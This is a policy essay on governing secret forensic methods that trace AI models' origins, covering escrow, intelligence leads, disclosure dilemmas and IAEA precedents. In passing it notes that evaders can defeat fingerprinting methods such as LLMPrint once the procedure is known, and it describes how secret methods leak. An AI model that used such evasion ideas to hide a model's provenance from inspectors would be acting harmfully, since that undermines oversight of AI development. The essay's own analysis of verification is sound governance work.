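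Checks that need less computation reveal more information. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a sample of them for checking. The sample includes some of the model's weights, which an inspectorate trying to hide A might not want to show.

### Where escrow can fail

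Two hostile states may not agree on any custodian, but they can make agreement easier by relying on the custodian for less. They don't have to trust it to leave the file unaltered, because the commitment would reveal any change. Keeping copies in several countries protects against loss, and dividing the key among several institutions protects against a single leak. If any three of five institutions can open the file, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking its part of the key, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.12 percent. However, institutions under pressure from the same government are not independent, and dividing the key no longer protects the method once inspectors open the file.

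Inspectors can also remember what they read. A guarded room can keep a set of 200 prompts, thousands of lines of code or a model's weights secret, but not a simple idea. An expert could remember the formulas for Thakur and Khoury's method after one reading. Someone who remembered LLMPrint's settings and opening instruction might be able to evade it.

The safest arrangement would be to let only neutral experts read the code. The rival could supply models for blind trials and help choose the experts. But people with nothing at stake may not look as hard. In the FST case, a state commission approved the program, but experts working for a defendant found the hidden function. Matthews and colleagues suggest paying outsiders who find faults in forensic software, and an escrow could reward its experts in the same way.

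Deposits also go out of date. A trial on today's models gives little evidence of how a method will perform on models built differently in three years' time, so the inspectorate will have to update its method. FST shows how easily the owner of a program can decide that a change is too small to report. Under a stricter rule, any change that alters a score on a fixed set of test models would count as a new method, with its own deposit, commitment and trials. The custodian would keep the old versions, because people may still dispute findings made with them.

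This rule would slow the inspectorate down. If each round of trials took six months and developers changed their designs every year, the inspectorate would spend about half its time using a method that nobody had tested on the latest models.

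## Keeping the method secret, as intelligence services do

An intelligence service can avoid setting up an escrow by keeping its method within its own government. Few rivals will then believe its findings, but it doesn't always need them to.

### What a hidden method can do

Evaders can't practice against a method they don't know exists. A method like LLMPrint, which evaders can usually beat once they know the procedure, could keep working for years if it stayed secret.

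Also, a government that trusts its own intelligence service might already accept 90 percent of the service's findings, in which case publishing the methods would gain little. The government could act without explaining itself, for example by tightening chip exports or pointing satellites at a suspected data center.

A state that detects an undeclared training run could also warn the rival government privately. If a company had hidden the run from that government, the government could stop the work without public embarrassment. If the government had ordered the run itself, it could back down without having to reverse a public denial. But the government could also ignore the warning, since no other state would know about it.

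Finally, the service can tell inspectors where to look. If they find their own evidence, they can present it without mentioning the secret method.

### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain why states often keep quiet about violations they would like to see punished. A state gets an "incrimination benefit" when others learn that a rival has broken the rules. It incurs an "adaptation cost" when the rival or anyone else changes its behavior after learning how the state found out. The state faces a disclosure dilemma only when disclosure would bring both.

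Releasing intelligence can help an adversary hide its activities. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States won support at home and abroad by publishing photographs of the Soviet missiles. But a CIA memo of March 1963 warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders then had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered, as Carnegie and Carson recount in the introduction to their book.

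A service can instead publish its conclusion without the sensitive details, which is known as scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson argue that this often fails because other governments can't check or build on a bare conclusion, and because they have reason to suspect manipulation, since the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome. The US advisory of September 2026 on distillation had both problems.

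Showing everything to a few allies is safer, but those allies may not be the states whose support matters. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board.

Their solution is an international organization that can keep secrets. It receives the evidence privately, has its own experts check it, and publishes only its conclusions. To do this, it needs secure storage and a reputation for neutral, technical judgment. Some risk of leaks is acceptable. Suppose *B* is the incrimination benefit, *K* is the adaptation cost if evaders learn the method, and *q* is the chance that the organization leaks it. If the organization's word is as convincing as publication, the state should share when:

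B > q × K

If *B* is 20 and *K* is 100, the state should not publish the method, but it should share it with any organization that has less than a 20 percent chance of leaking it.

One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organization expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. They still find the protection useful because it keeps most other states out. Such protection could be less useful to an AI inspectorate, since the states with the best hackers may also be the ones most able to train powerful models in secret.

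### Did protecting secrets bring the IAEA more intelligence?

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the theory on the IAEA. The agency used to concentrate on verifying what its members declared. In the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, it began accepting intelligence from some members about others, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book. It also became better at protecting that intelligence.

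This allowed Carnegie and Carson to compare the periods before and after the change. They collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and analyzed every known case of a state seeking nuclear weapons. Their study, *Replication Data for*, lists documents from the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research archives. Their theory predicted that once the agency could protect secrets, states would share more of them, especially about rivals, and potential violators would be more cautious because they were more likely to be caught.

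The results matched both predictions. Better protection led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

The result on sharing is probably more reliable than the one on facilities. The reforms came as the Cold War was ending, and its end also changed which states wanted nuclear weapons and how willing the major powers were to cooperate. Carnegie and Carson try to control for other influences, but a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of changes that happened at the same time. The data on sharing must also have gaps, because researchers can count a secret disclosure only if some record of it later becomes public.

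Even if both results hold, they concern intelligence about nuclear programs, much of which describes particular places and people. A forensic method, by contrast, is a tool the service hopes to use again. The service might readily tell an inspectorate what it concluded about model B but be much less willing to share the method.

### When publicity encourages more violations

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson also argue that exposing a violation can weaken an agreement in two ways, even if the evidence is perfect and the disclosure reveals no secrets. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and that nobody will think much worse of them if they cheat too. Or they may feel threatened by the violation and break the rules to defend themselves.

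Their mathematical model has three countries. The first decides whether to violate an agreement. The second, the enforcer, sees what the first has done and chooses whether to reveal it. If the enforcer reveals a violation, the violator can return to compliance or accept punishment. The third country learns of the violation only if the enforcer reveals it, and then decides whether to violate the agreement too. The enforcer should hide the violation if the violator is unlikely to back down and others are likely to follow, and publicize it otherwise.

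A simplified version of the argument gives a rough test. Let *c* be the chance that exposure makes the violator comply, and *F* the expected number of other states that will follow if it does not. Hiding the violation leaves one violator. Exposing it leaves (1 − c)(1 + F) on average, so exposure reduces the number of violators if:

F < c / (1 − c)

If there is an even chance that the violator will comply, exposure helps as long as fewer than one other state is expected to follow. If the chance is only 20 percent, exposure does harm once the expected number of states that follow is above 0.25. This calculation treats all violations as equally serious and ignores any deterrent effect on future violators.

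Carnegie and Carson (2014) tested the theory on 13 nuclear programs that US intelligence had identified before the states openly demonstrated a weapon. Declassified documents showed that American leaders concealed violations when they thought a program was irreversible and likely to provoke others. In other cases, they shared what they knew to reassure other states and organize punishment.

The argument may apply strongly to AI. A government that learned of a rival's secret training run might start one of its own within months, much faster than most states could build a nuclear weapon. But hiding a violation that involves an open-weight model is risky, because any competent outsider can examine the model and publish the findings. Other states would then learn about both the violation and the cover-up.

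Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued for treating violations consistently. He asked whether South Korea and Egypt had breached their obligations in 2004 and 2005 and, if so, why the agency's board had not reported them to the UN Security Council. A service that kept quiet about some undeclared training runs would face similar questions.

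### Using secret leads to find open evidence

In *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014), the nuclear policy researcher James Acton writes that intelligence services are more flexible than inspectorates and better at finding the first signs of hidden activity. Inspectorates have the legitimacy to visit sites and to confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton concludes that services need to share intelligence with inspectorates for verification to work, even though a service may expose its source and an inspectorate may start to look like the service's agent.

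The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used intelligence as "lead evidence", to help prosecutors find other evidence, and introduced procedures to protect confidential material. The United States then shared more intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, according to Carnegie and Carson.

In model forensics, the process could work as follows:

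1. The service's secret method suggests that model B descends from an undeclared model trained at a particular laboratory.
2. The service tells the inspectorate which model and laboratory to examine, but not how it knows.
3. The inspectorate applies published tests to B and any related models it can obtain. It also asks for training records and, if the agreement allows, visits the laboratory's data center.
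4. It bases any accusation entirely on what it has found itself.

A good lead can make a match on an ordinary test much more reliable. In the earlier example, with a 95 percent detection rate, a 1 percent false-match rate and one violation per 100 models, about half of the matches were correct. If the inspectorate uses the same test only on models that the service has named, and half of those involve violations, about 99 percent of the matches will be correct.

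A government that doesn't trust the service has no reason to believe that half of the service's leads are good. If it gives the lead no weight, it will still put the chance that the accusation is right at only about 50%. The inspectorate therefore needs more open evidence to persuade this government than to persuade itself.

The lead must also come from something other than the published test. If the service secretly ran that test on 1,000 models and reported one that matched, the inspectorate would get the same match when it repeated the test and would learn nothing new. The inspectorate should ask whether the service has already used the test and, if so, look for a different kind of evidence.

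There may be no open evidence. If only the secret method can detect a particular disguise, published tests will show no match and the rival may refuse a visit. The service must then decide whether the case is important enough to justify revealing the method.

### Leads that point only at rivals

A state that supplies secret leads can influence whom inspectors investigate. It has reason to report a rival's violations but little reason to report an ally's or its own. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state, and this has led the agency to examine Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan.

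Russia has complained about the IAEA's use of intelligence. The agency called its newer approach to inspections "information-driven", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven", according to Carnegie Endowment (2012), a commentary from an American think tank. Russia feared that the agency might use bad information and so provide cover for American interference in countries where Russia had interests.

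An AI inspectorate could reduce this bias more easily than a nuclear one. It could run its published tests on every open-weight model above a certain size, including those from the states that supply leads. The leads would then determine only which models received extra attention. The inspectorate could also report how many leads it had received about each state and how many it had confirmed, as long as the totals were large enough not to reveal a source.

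This would not remove the bias entirely, because inspectors would still depend on intelligence services to tell them about models that never leave a secret server.

### The documents that Iran could not see

During an IAEA inquiry, Iran spent years disputing documents that it had not fully seen. Member states had given the agency these documents, known as the "alleged studies", which linked Iranian work to the development of a nuclear warhead. Iran denied doing the work and asked for the originals, or at least copies. In an *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, the agency's head asked the states that had supplied the documents to let him share them with Iran, and asked Iran to explain which details were true and which, as it claimed, might have been fabricated.

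In a public statement, the IAEA (2009) said that it had limited means to independently verify information from others, so it compared such information with other sources and its own findings. It had told its board about all the outside information on Iran that it had vetted and that the suppliers had allowed it to share with Iran.

This left the agency open to criticism from both sides. Some member states accused it of withholding information from its own board, a charge ElBaradei called "politically motivated and totally baseless" in the *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* argued that the agency was too trusting. It said that ElBaradei and some of his advisers had at first doubted the papers, and that Western states and Israel might have been tempted to produce material that seemed to confirm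 them. This suggests a motive for fabrication but does not show that any took place.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that the agency published a detailed analysis in November 2011 and called its information "overall, credible", because a wide variety of independent sources agreed on the technical content, people and dates. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no concrete results. Iran gave its written explanations in August 2015, and inspectors then held technical meetings and visited sites.

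The inspectors' conclusions gave the earlier intelligence mixed support:

| What the earlier information indicated | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Iran had set up organizations to coordinate work relevant to a nuclear weapon | Iran denied having a weapons program but confirmed much of the information about the organizations. The IAEA concluded that a suitable structure had existed before the end of 2003 |
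| Iran's program had kilograms of uranium metal available | Any such material would have been within the normal uncertainty of nuclear accounting |
| Iran was designing a process to make uranium salts outside its declared program | The design was flawed and worse than the technology Iran already had in its declared program |
| Iran had tried to buy equipment useful for developing a weapon | Iran confirmed asking about a high-speed camera, but said it was for conventional purposes. It denied that a named company had tried to buy high-speed switches |

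The report did not end the dispute. Israel later seized about half a ton of Iranian nuclear files. The files identified facilities and activities unknown to the IAEA, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) recounts that the agency's evaluation of information in 2018 and 2019 raised new questions about possible undeclared material. In 2024, Iran still said that the agency relied on unreliable information and inauthentic documents, according to Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2024).

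The IAEA made the most progress when it could question Iranian officials, visit sites and check accounts. The secret papers gave it reasons to ask, but Iran could always call them forgeries. Forensic evidence about an open-weight model is harder to dismiss this way, because the accused can't plausibly call its own published file a forgery, though it could still say that about model A.

The inquiry was also slow, with the final report coming 13 years after the IAEA's concerns began to grow in 2002. An AI inspectorate that took even two years might finish after the model was obsolete.

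### How a secret wears out

A secret method can lose its value through leaks, independent discovery or use. Leaks can do serious damage even when the owner gets some warning. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the code to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

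Other researchers can also discover the same method. If a service had secretly developed a fingerprint based on very short answers a few years ago, *One Token Is Enough* and *Forty Questions* would since have made the idea public. AI will probably make such discoveries more frequent, as it already has with software flaws.

Using a secret method can also reveal information. If an evader has tested a disguised model against every published method and then receives a private warning about that model, the evader will know that the service has either an unpublished method or a human source. After several warnings, the evader can compare the models the service caught with those it seems to have missed. The service can make this harder by waiting before it acts, or by acting only when it could have learned the same thing another way, but it then gets less use out of the method.

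Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the method leaks and a 15 percent chance that someone else discovers it. The service also uses it five times a year, with a 2 percent chance of exposure each time. The chance that it remains secret for a year is:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.73

The chance that the method is still secret is 53 percent after two years and 39 percent after three. If the annual chance of independent discovery rises to 40 percent, the method is more likely than not to be exposed after little more than a year. These figures are only examples, but they show why a service should not plan on keeping a method secret for a decade.

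Published research also reduces how much a secret method adds, even while it stays secret. Suppose published methods catch 70 of 100 disguised models and a secret method catches 80. If 65 models are caught by both, the secret method adds only 15. The service should use that figure to judge how much the secret is worth.

Carnegie and Carson note that disclosure does little harm if the target already knows the method or will inevitably learn it through a leak or a technical advance. This now applies to the basic principles of many fingerprints. Thakur and Khoury have published their formulas, and Wang and colleagues have published their code, so hiding a similar method would do little to stop evaders. But hiding it would prevent outside experts from finding mistakes in the service's version.

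A service can still have secrets that aren't in published papers. It may hold unreleased models, have a larger reference set than academic researchers can assemble, or know from a human source which two models to compare. Its choice of prompts may also remain useful after everyone knows the principle.

### Reviewing secrets every year

Intelligence services tend to keep a secret after its value has fallen, because they would take the blame for disclosing it too early, while outsiders bear much of the harm if they disclose it too late. The United States government faces a similar problem when its agencies find a software flaw. It uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker, who can then protect users, or to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

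Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, a board from ten departments and agencies considers each flaw. Its members come from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. A White House official leads the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year.

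The charter lists four groups of considerations, which a government could adapt to forensic methods:

| Consideration | Question about a software flaw | Question about a forensic method |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | How much harm could attackers do, and how likely are they to find the flaw? | How likely are evaders to discover the method, and could outside experts find errors in it? |
| Intelligence and law enforcement | How useful is the flaw, and are there other ways to get the same information? | How many violations does the method catch that published methods miss? |
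| Business | How would companies react if they learned that the government had known? | Would developers still cooperate with the service? |
| International relations | How would other countries react? | Would other governments accept findings from a method they could not examine? |

Critics of the process object that some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. A service that buys a forensic tool from a contractor should therefore also buy the right to review and disclose how the tool works.

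Critics also dislike the NSA's role as secretariat, because the agency uses many of the flaws itself. A board for forensic methods could give this job to an office that doesn't use the methods. The board should also include someone responsible for persuading other governments, and an independent expert with security clearance who can look for errors.

Outsiders can see little of what the US board decides. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that the board had considered in earlier years. Those ten suggest that repeated review can change a decision, but outsiders can't judge how often because the government didn't say how many flaws it kept secret.

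An annual review may be too slow for forensic methods. The board should also meet when someone publishes a similar method, when the service suspects a leak, when the method produces a false match, and before the government uses a finding in a public accusation. The government could make secrecy expire after a year unless the board votes to renew it, so that the service has to justify keeping the method secret. An inspector general should be able to search the service's records for methods the service failed to submit to the board.
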